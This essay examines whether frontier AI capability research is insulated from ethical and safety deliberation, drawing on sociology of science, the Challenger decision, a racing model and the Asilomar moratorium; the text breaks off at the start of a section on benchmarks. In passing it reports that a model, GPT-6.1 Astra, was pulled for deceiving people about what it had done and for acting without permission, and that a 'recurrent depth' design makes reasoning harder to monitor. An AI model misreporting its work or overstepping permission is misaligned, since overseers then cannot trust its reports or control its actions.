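# Whether AI capability research is insulated from ethical and safety deliberation

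## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which write text and software, solve problems and operate computers on request. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build them. Much of their effort goes into capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. People have long argued about how dangerous such systems are, whom they harm, and whether anyone should build them at all. The insulation claim is that researchers answer to their own technical standards, while this debate about ethics and safety takes place elsewhere and has little effect on their work. Sociologists have several theories of why a science might separate itself in this way. Whether AI research has done so depends on particular decisions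 and the people who made them.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. The choice of research direction comes before all of these. Research leaders and executives decide which model designs to try and how much computing power each project gets, and these decisions can affect safety. When OpenAI announced its model Astra in September 2026, reports circulated that it uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), the technique lowers cost and improves performance but makes the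 reasoning harder to monitor. Several safety researchers objected at launch, but the design had been settled long before, so their objections don't show what anyone inside OpenAI said while the choice was open.

Staff then gather and clean the training data. Filtering at this point can remove dangerous technical knowledge and private or copyrighted material. Next comes pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Top management decides on a commitment of that size. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

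In post-training, engineers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning runs, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. They alternate training with testing until the results meet a specification, so whoever writes the specification largely decides what counts as finished. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. It is often unclear who acts on the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one framework for giving too little detail on which bodies take part in its process of planning, evaluating and deciding, although the framework mentions "senior decision-makers".

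Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before release or sometimes instead of it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did, and that Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act, which has exemptions for research, covers such use. Staff can use these models to help build their successors, so internal deployment is as much a research decision as a product decision. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as free of external accountability. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*,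 proposed that each developer set up a team to test models and restrict access before internal use, with a board to oversee it.

The people who make decisions are easiest to identify when a model is released. Executives decide whether to release it, though others may be able to delay the release. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a model until it meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Governments have also begun to take part in these decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

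### A strong and a weak form

In its strong form, the insulation claim holds that moral and safety debate has no effect on which directions researchers choose or which ones executives fund. Researchers choose by technical promise, and executives by commercial promise. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, comes close to this view. It describes a field organised around the question of how to build better AI systems. In his account, peers judge these systems by scientific standards, such as whether they perform as well as their makers claim, and the field's rules for publishing and sharing work give risks to society no specific role. The state steps in later, "only once all the most important questions have been answered". But Shevlane was studying how researchers shared their work between 2019 and 2021, not how companies decide what to train, and he also recorded some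 minor successes in changing the field's rules.

In the weaker form of the claim, the debate does reach research, but only at release, when the model already exists, and it covers only how to build the model, never whether to. Evidence can refute the part about timing without refuting the part about scope. Anthropic's postponed training run is roughly that kind of evidence. Amodei explained the delay as time to improve safeguards and said that no incident had prompted it. If his account is right, a safety consideration changed a decision months before there was anything to release. In the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did consider whether to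 build, then, but his answer left the programme in place.

### Three questions to ask of any record

To test either form against a real decision, one can ask:

1. Did anyone raise the moral or safety consideration while the decision was still open?
2. Did the people who raised it have information and standing? That is, did they know enough about the system to make the case, and did the deciders have to reckon with it?
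3. Did the decision differ from the one that technical and commercial criteria alone would have produced?

Shortly before Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that someone might use the model to make biological weapons, according to a Bloomberg account retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The staff who raised the concern had the expertise to judge it and access to Amodei, and the launch was delayed as a result. The episode doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had gone badly. It still refutes the strong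 form read literally, if one accepts an account that draws on Amodei's own words and flatters him. A defender of the strong form could then claim only that such cases are rare.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes companies in which engineers work separately from the managers and compliance staff whose job is to think about a system's wider effects. The compliance staff may have a mandate to object but too little understanding of the design to change it, while the engineers who understand the design take no part in discussing its effects. A company organised like this could have both an ethics board and engineers with serious worries without either influencing any technical decision.

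The comparison with technical and commercial criteria is the hardest to settle, because safety and commercial interest often favor the same decision. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, because an assistant that lies about its work is both a hazard and a bad product. A company indifferent to safety might have cancelled the release too. Decisions in which caution went against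 the company's commercial interests are better evidence, which is why the funding round matters in the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Insulation and override

A decision that matches commercial interests could result from either insulation or override. Under insulation, moral or safety considerations do not reach the people who decide, or those people do not count them as reasons. Under override, the people who decide consider them but give more weight to something else, such as competition or revenue.

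Suppose a developer has built a model that can imitate any voice from ten seconds of audio, and an engineer finds during testing that it makes telephone fraud easy. She files a note in a system that the launch committee never opens, and the committee approves the launch after considering sound quality, running costs and a rival's schedule. This is insulation. It would be override if she presented her finding to the committee and the members accepted it and debated a delay, but kept the launch date because the rival was about to launch. Customers would receive the same model on the same day in both cases, but the two problems need very different remedies. Giving the engineer a seat on the committee would fix the first but not the second, which would need a rule that binds both companies.

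A harder case falls in between, where the committee hears the engineer as a formality. It helps to ask whether any finding she might have brought could have stopped the launch. If none could, the case counts as insulation, even though the committee heard her.

A concern can also be partly overridden. Alongside the postponed training run, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Global News interprets the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. The concern had reached the decision-maker, since Amodei had raised it himself, but the policy still dropped most of the delay he recommended.

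### Whose concern, and about what

All three questions must be asked separately about safety and ethics, because a yes for one does not imply a yes for the other. Safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. AI ethics is the study of the moral questions AI raises, including bias, labour, consent, power and whether a system should exist at all. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe communities that have developed in relative isolation, with different methods and institutions. A developer might therefore test rigorously whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, yet have no procedure for asking whether the people whose writing was used to train it agreed to that use.

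Researchers' private worries are also distinct from what their institutions do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers that ran in the summer of 2024. From a list of possible harms, respondents most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When asked for their greatest worry, 10.6% named malicious use, 4.5% bias and only 3% existential risk. So worry is common, and a good part of it is ethical. But 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the response rate was under 8%. A worried researcher may also work in a place where no one is responsible for hearing those worries. In interviews reported in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), some people who build AI treated ethical concerns as the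 responsibility of others, such as the product team, which suggests how this happens.

### What the records can show

Published papers are the easiest record to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. This is good evidence of what these institutions choose to study and publish, but poor evidence of whether safety research influences how models are built, since a company can publish an excellent safety paper without changing how it trains its next model. Papers also cover a shrinking share of the work because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes, companies now build the leading models in private and increasingly do the safety research themselves.

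Company policies show what a developer has committed to do while they are in force, but not whether it did so. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having defined the fourth in the promised detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy does set capability thresholds for the fourth. Whichever side is right, a reader who took the 2023 text as the rule in force in 2025 would have been wrong.

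A system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model, gives a closer view of practice. It contains test results and sometimes dates; OpenAI's card is the source for the six months of internal GPT-4 use. But the developer writes the card, usually for a model it has already decided to release, so system cards contain the least information about models that a company held back or never trained. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models. The governance information would be the most relevant to who had standing.

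Court filings can contain evidence that companies would never volunteer, such as internal emails that show who warned whom and when. However, lawyers pick those documents to win a case, so an email that hurts one side may not show how the company usually works. Filings with financial regulators have a different slant, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 sets out who can elect its directors and contains about 94 pages of risk factors, including that its models may take harmful actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The list shows that management knew of a danger, but not whether that knowledge changed any research.

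Leaks are most useful for showing whether anyone raised a concern. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarises an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, and that some have questioned whether to continue training more capable ones. That is debate inside the companies, before release, about whether to build. But anonymous sources are usually discontented, and they may not know how management responded to the complaint. Testimony comes from named people, sometimes under oath, but it is limited by memory and self-interest, and former employees have no firsthand knowledge of what happened after they left. Interviews have similar limits. Shevlane spoke to 42 people in AI research and still could not freely observe decisions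 inside the laboratories.

All these records are biased towards release, which matters for testing the weaker form of the claim. Companies publish system cards, journalists ask questions and governments ask for access at release, whereas a choice of model design or a decision to deploy internally may leave no record that outsiders can read. Moral and safety considerations would therefore seem to cluster at release even if staff had raised them just as often two years earlier. The lack of earlier records is equally consistent with nobody having raised them.

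## Sociological accounts of why research separates itself from moral debate

Outsiders have few records of the early stages of AI development, so theories of why research separates itself from moral debate can help them know what to look for. Sociologists developed most of these theories by studying other sciences, decades before frontier AI models existed. Some theories attribute the separation to what scientists believe about their job, and others to how organisations handle rules and information. A rival account is that moral debate does reach the people who decide, but competition overrides it.

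### What scientists take their job to be

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture in Munich, Max Weber argued that scientists can tell people how to master life technically, but that no science can establish whether they should want to. He gave the example of doctors, who learn how to keep a patient alive and take for granted that they should, even when the patient begs to die. He thought that people's ultimate values conflict and that no observation or calculation can show which of them is right.

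From this Weber drew a rule of conduct, usually called value-freedom, that professors should keep their moral and political convictions out of the lecture room. Students have to sit silent there and need the course for their careers, so a lecturer who preaches takes advantage of them. Professors may argue as they like in the press or at public meetings. Weber still wanted teachers to confront students with "inconvenient" facts and to explain the side effects of pursuing any goal they might choose. A chemist who follows him may warn that a process will poison a river, but may not claim that chemistry proves the river matters more than the factory.

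Weber remarked that a technician also has to choose between evils, but that someone else has usually set his goal. This describes an engineer at a frontier developer fairly well, since executives have already decided to pursue a more capable model. If researchers there think as Weber did, they will readily report hazards but leave the decision whether to build the model to executives, voters or their own consciences. They would discuss safety in technical meetings as a matter of information, but leave out much of AI ethics.

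The American sociologist Robert Merton paid more attention to the rules that scientists enforce on one another. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) took the goal of science to be extending certified knowledge and described four norms that serve it. Universalism requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. Communism, as he called it, means that findings belong to everyone and the discoverer gets only recognition. Disinterestedness rests on the scrutiny of fellow experts, which gives scientists little chance to profit from false claims. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence. Scientists learn these norms through instruction and example, and they become indignant at colleagues who break them.

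None of Merton's four norms requires scientists to consider how others may use a result. The norm of open communication even discourages caution, because colleagues condemn scientists who suppress a discovery, even those with no ulterior motive. Merton's *Science and the Social Order* (1938) quotes the sociologist George Lundberg as saying that it is not a chemist's business whether his new explosive will blow up cathedrals or build tunnels through mountains. Merton thought such talk served to protect science. He called the ideal of pure science "a defense against the invasion of norms that limit directions of potential advance" (quoted in First Things' *Purity and objectivity*). Once scientists let a church, a government or an industry judge their work by its own criteria, they risk coming under its control.

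The defence has sometimes failed. Merton recorded that several public figures proposed moratoria on science in the 1930s, and that 22 Cambridge scientists signed a 1936 letter urging a programme to dissociate science from warfare. American scientists showed little interest. He suspected that the British movement, whatever its motives, might also remove one source of public hostility to science. In a later footnote he added that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work.

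Merton's norms fit university AI research better than they fit frontier developers. He considered common ownership of findings incompatible with technology as private property, and the companies now build their leading models in private. AI researchers who hold to his norms can be expected to resist withholding results on safety grounds. But they lose that basis for objecting if their company already withholds results for commercial reasons, and any insulation that remains needs a different explanation. The British episode suggests that researchers will take up social responsibility when critics threaten their freedom to work, and may lose interest when the threat passes.

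### Puzzles, peers and boundaries

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, thought that separation from society made scientists better at their work. Researchers in a mature field share a paradigm, his term for a set of exemplary solved problems from which they learn what good questions and answers look like. Because they need not keep arguing over first principles, they can concentrate on what Kuhn called puzzles, small, difficult problems that they have reason to think they can solve. A cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that its members cannot state with the concepts and instruments they have.

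Kuhn thought that insulation from outside opinion made mature sciences unusually efficient. A scientist who writes only for colleagues with the same standards can ignore what everyone else thinks and get on to the next problem sooner. Education strengthens the effect, because science students rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work and seldom meet rival views of their subject. But Kuhn wrote that the insulation was never complete, and he excluded engineers and many doctors from his description because they have to take on problems that urgently need solving, whether or not they have the tools.

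The description only partly fits staff at AI laboratories, because they do a great deal of engineering. To the extent that it fits, researchers are likely to consider a concern once someone has turned it into a puzzle, preferably one with a benchmark and a score to improve. Evaluators can write a test for whether a model helps people grow a pathogen. They would struggle to write one for whether novelists agreed to the use of their books, and they could not use a score to decide whether to build the model at all. Safety concerns are therefore likely to enter research more than ethical ones do, and researchers are likely to adopt the safety problems that are easiest to measure, which may not be the most serious.

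Kuhn described scientists as sharing values and mostly agreeing. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought such accounts left out power. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, Bourdieu (1975) accused the official sociology of science of treating the scientific community as exceptional and overlooking domination within it. He instead described science as a field in which researchers compete for authority. That authority combines technical ability with power over others, and in an autonomous field only competitors can confer it. In a passage quoted in *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, he wrote that scientists tend to have as clients "only their most rigorous and vigorous competitors". In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu observed that even upheavals start inside such a field, because a newcomer has to win standing under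 the existing rules before anyone will listen to a proposal to change them.

For an AI laboratory, this means that who raises an objection matters as much as the objection itself. A famous machine learning researcher who warns about a project would probably get an answer, but a philosopher, a union or a group of affected residents with the same warning probably would not, unless someone with technical standing took it up. Bourdieu's idea also shows how a field can lose its autonomy without becoming more open to ethics. Frontier developers depend on investors and customers, so their researchers no longer work only for their peers, but these groups may care even less about moral questions.

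Scientists also defend the boundary around their work, and they move it when they need to. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists mark some questions as scientific and others as outside science. He argued that it helps them win authority and careers, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist and popular lecturer John Tyndall, who praised science for its practical usefulness when arguing against the clergy, but as the pursuit of theory for its own sake when arguing against engineers, who could claim to be more useful still.

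AI companies have similar incentives. One would expect a company to call a project research when a regulator asks about it and a product when investors do, and to call an objection a policy question when answering it would slow the work. The dispute over whether the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act cover internal deployment is a good place to look for this behavior, since a company gains a legal advantage there if the label "research" is accepted. For Weber, the line between facts and values follows from logic and should stay where it is, whereas in Gieryn's account of boundary-work, speakers move the line to suit their interests.

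### Rules on paper and work in practice

Frontier developers are also companies, with policies, committees and reporting lines. In their influential 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. Governments, funders and the public expect a serious organisation to have certain departments and procedures, so it adopts them whether or not they help with the work.

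The adopted rules tend to clash with the work because they are too general for particular problems, they cost money, and different outsiders demand incompatible things. Managers would lose legitimacy by dropping the rules and efficiency by enforcing them strictly, so they practice decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while letting daily work go on as before. To keep this up, they state goals vaguely, delegate to professionals and avoid close inspection, while everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. This does not require anyone to lie, and the staff who wrote the policy may believe in it completely. Meyer and Rowan offered this as theory, with illustrations from schools, hospitals and firms, and did not test it on their own data.

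If the theory is right about AI developers, frontier safety frameworks should have appeared when outsiders began to expect them, and should resemble one another more than the companies do. They should be vaguest about who makes decisions and who checks them. Reviewers did mark one framework down for this, although careless drafting would produce the same vagueness. The more important prediction is that the people who run training will make the same choices they would have made without a framework.

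### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because of the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it, apparently overriding their engineers.

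The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the archives and interviewed participants, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published in 1996, she disputed that reading. By her account the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and years of following them had made a damaged seal seem acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and described it as a sequence that repeated itself over several flights:

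1. A sign of danger appears. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They tested rings with worse damage than the flight had caused, and the rings still sealed.
4. Officials accept the risk. Erosion up to a certain depth now counts as normal.
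5. The shuttle flies and comes back, and its return becomes evidence at the next review.

When worse damage appeared, the sequence began again from the new baseline. In January 1985, during the coldest launch until then, gas got past a primary ring. Later that year engineers found a joint in which the primary ring had burned through and the backup ring had started to erode. Each review had a technical justification, and none moved the limit very far.

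Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing something even when nobody hides it. This was her explanation for why nobody higher up corrected the engineers. At NASA and its contractors, each specialist saw only part of the evidence. Flights with undamaged joints came between flights with damaged ones, so there was no clear trend. Reports got shorter as they moved up through the levels of review, until a long analysis of erosion became a line or two saying that the risk was acceptable. The safety staff who should have checked the engineers depended on them for information.

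Thiokol's engineers therefore had one evening to overturn a record they had helped build. They could show serious damage on the coldest flight, but a warm flight had shown damage too, and by NASA's usual standards their charts did not prove that cold was the cause. Vaughan accepted that budgets and schedules put pressure on everyone. She thought the pressure had worked slowly, by shaping what people regarded as normal, and that the managers believed that night that they were demanding good engineering.

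Signs of the same drift at an AI developer would be visible in how it handles test results. A result that would once have delayed a release might be listed as a known limitation a year later, after several releases have passed without disaster. The company might revise its thresholds shortly after a model approaches them, with a respectable technical reason each time. Evaluators might see something strange in a transcript, while executives see only a passing score. If this happens, the company's decisions are insulated from safety concerns even though it discusses safety constantly, because the concerns reach decision-makers in a form they don't recognize as concerning.

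### When deliberation takes place and loses

If competition alone can explain what developers do, these sociological accounts are unnecessary. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman make the best-known version of this argument in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

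Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, where the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It stays behind only if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, an enmity of 1 raises the chance to 80%, while an enmity of 0.2 lets the leader take every precaution and still win.

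The teams are safer when they know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams choose full safety and there are no disasters. If the same two teams can see each other's capabilities, the average risk rises to about 42%, because they often turn out to be nearly level. Adding rivals also raises the risk, which reaches 60% for five teams with the same μ and *e* and no knowledge of any capability.

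Every team in the model understands the danger and would prefer to avoid it, so better ethics training or a more senior safety officer would change nothing. A bigger lead, less hostility between the teams, or an agreement that binds all of them would help. However, the model makes the restrictive assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that precautions always slow a team down. When a safer model is also a better product, as in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a company gives up less by being careful.

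An explanation based on competition predicts a different pattern from theories of insulation. Developers should cut precautions when a rival catches up and keep them when their lead is comfortable, and the people who make the cuts should be able to say what they are giving up. Amodei seems to have followed this pattern when he chose a much shorter wait before internal use than he had recommended.

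### Whether researchers should be left alone

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended the separation of research from moral debate. *The Republic of Science* (1962) described research as coordination by mutual adjustment, in which scientists choose their next step in light of one another's published results. He considered the market, in which people adjust to prices, a special case of the same process. He compared scientists to a group assembling an enormous jigsaw, who will finish soonest if they all work in sight of each other and respond to each piece as someone places it. A supervisor who gave them orders would limit the group to what one person could think of. In Polanyi's view, no scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements keep standards consistent. He therefore concluded that outsiders can stop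 research but cannot direct it well.

Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what research will be good for. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about practical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded that summer. Polanyi told the story to show that governments cannot pick useful research in advance, but it also implies that scientists who cannot foresee the uses of their work cannot vouch that it is harmless. His argument also suits frontier AI poorly because it relies on scientists adjusting their work to one another's published results, and a company that keeps its results to itself has largely withdrawn from that process. Inside such a company, top management decides on the largest training runs, which is closer to the central direction Polanyi opposed than to coordination among independent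 scientists.

A different objection is that researchers cannot keep moral values out of their conclusions even when no one interferes with their work. The value-free ideal allows morality to limit how scientists treat their subjects or which topics they choose, but not to influence the core judgements of science, such as whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued against this ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or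 rejecting a hypothesis.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model gives real help to someone making a toxin. Before testing, the staff put the chance that it does at 20%. If the model is dangerous, each attempt by the testers has a 5% chance of exposing the fact. They make 50 attempts and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous has fallen to about 1.9%. Whether they may now call it safe depends on the costs. Say that holding back a harmless model would cost $10 million, and write *p* for the chance of danger and *L* for the loss from releasing a dangerous model. Release makes sense when

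*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × $10 million.

If *L* is $90 million, the company can tolerate a *p* of up to 10%, and 16 clean attempts would have been enough. If *L* is $10 billion, it can tolerate only about 0.1%, and the testers need 108 clean attempts. The 50 attempts they made are therefore enough in the first case but far too few in the second.

Someone has to decide how large *L* is and whose losses it includes. A company may arrive at the smaller figure if it counts only its own legal liability, but will arrive at the larger if it counts the people the toxin might kill. Staff make this decision even if they never discuss it. If they stop at 50 attempts because the schedule had room for 50, they have accepted a level of risk without knowing how high it is.

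In 1956 Richard Jeffrey defended the ideal of value-free science by arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas's 2000 paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* strengthened this answer by showing that the judgement begins earlier, when researchers describe what they have seen. In her main example, research on whether dioxin causes cancer, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a hazard. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off when deciding whether a half-useful answer to a dangerous question counts as a failure.

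In a later book, Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence researchers demand but may never replace evidence. A public authority could set that standard of evidence in advance and leave researchers to apply it. This would relieve them of the largest moral choice, though not of the many small ones they make in their descriptions. It would also give someone outside the laboratory a say before testing begins, which Polanyi wanted to avoid.

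### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

Molecular biologists once stopped their own research to consider its dangers. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, with DNA that could enter these bacteria. In 1971 other biologists objected that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he put the experiment off. As the techniques became easier, more researchers grew worried. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself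 in bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, but researchers appear to have complied.

About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed on a graded scheme in which riskier experiments needed stricter containment. The containment was partly physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and partly biological, using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that scientists should not yet do some experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, three of biological containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Laboratories that ignored them could lose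 their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

The moratorium is a very strong counterexample to the claim that research is insulated from safety deliberation. Scientists raised the concern before most of the experiments were done. They had the expertise to make the case and the prestige to get a hearing, as Bourdieu would have expected. Work that promised discoveries and prizes waited for months, and some of it for years. It also helped that the scientists faced little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first prominent company to use the technique, started only in 1976. Supporters of the competition account can fairly argue that the moratorium succeeded because no race for profits had yet begun.

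The meeting's record on ethics is much weaker. The organisers confined it to laboratory hazards, which excluded biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings, and the question of who should decide whether anyone ought to develop such powers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Later critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argued that biologists had made themselves the only people qualified to solve the problem by defining it as one of containment. In Gieryn's terms, the participants accepted some limits on their freedom inside the boundary but kept control over where the boundary lay.

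Decades later, Berg said the omission had been deliberate, because the meeting lasted only a few days and altering human genes seemed too remote a prospect to make rules about. He had a point, since a conference on everything biology might lead to could easily have ended without agreement, and the moratorium might then have collapsed. But his reply explains the narrow agenda better than the narrow guest list. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local citizens studied the new guidelines. After several months, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions. Its members did not need training in molecular biology to reach a workable decision, though they too kept mostly to safety.

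### What would count for or against each account

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same company. Researchers might set moral questions aside for Weber's reasons while their managers decouple policy from practice and their chief executive worries about a rival. Different observations would count against each account.

| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
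| Value-freedom (Weber) | Researchers report hazards but regard the decision to build as someone else's | Research teams debate the purpose of a project as part of their technical work |
| Scientific norms (Merton) | Researchers object when colleagues withhold results for safety reasons | Researchers withhold dangerous results without outside pressure, and colleagues approve |
| Puzzle-solving (Kuhn) | A concern gains attention only after someone devises a way to measure it | A laboratory drops or redesigns a project over a concern that nobody can measure |
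| Autonomy of the field (Bourdieu) | The same warning succeeds from an eminent researcher and fails from an outsider | Outsiders without technical reputations change a training decision by argument |
| Boundary-work (Gieryn) | A company calls the same project research or product depending on who asks | A company keeps to one description even when another would bring legal or financial advantage |
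| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Training decisions look the same before and after a company adopts a safety framework | A framework stops a training run that managers wanted to continue |
| Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy (Vaughan) | Thresholds loosen after uneventful releases, and executives see only summaries of worrying results | A company keeps its thresholds when a model crosses them, and detailed findings reach the board |
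| Competition (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) | Decision-makers discuss a precaution, accept its value and drop it because a rival is close | Precautions stay equally weak when a company has a long lead or its rivals face the same rule |

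## Benchmarks as the field's own standard of success

Kuhn's account suggests that AI researchers will take up a concern once someone turns it into a puzzle with a score. If so, whoever designs the scores has a good deal of influence over which concerns researchers take up. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples, the score usually comes from a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

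### From a research question to a ranking

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard. One of its examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. With MNIST, researchers turned the broad question of whether computers can read handwriting into a ranking:

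1. Someone chooses a task. Reading handwriting becomes the narrower job of naming a single digit in a small picture.
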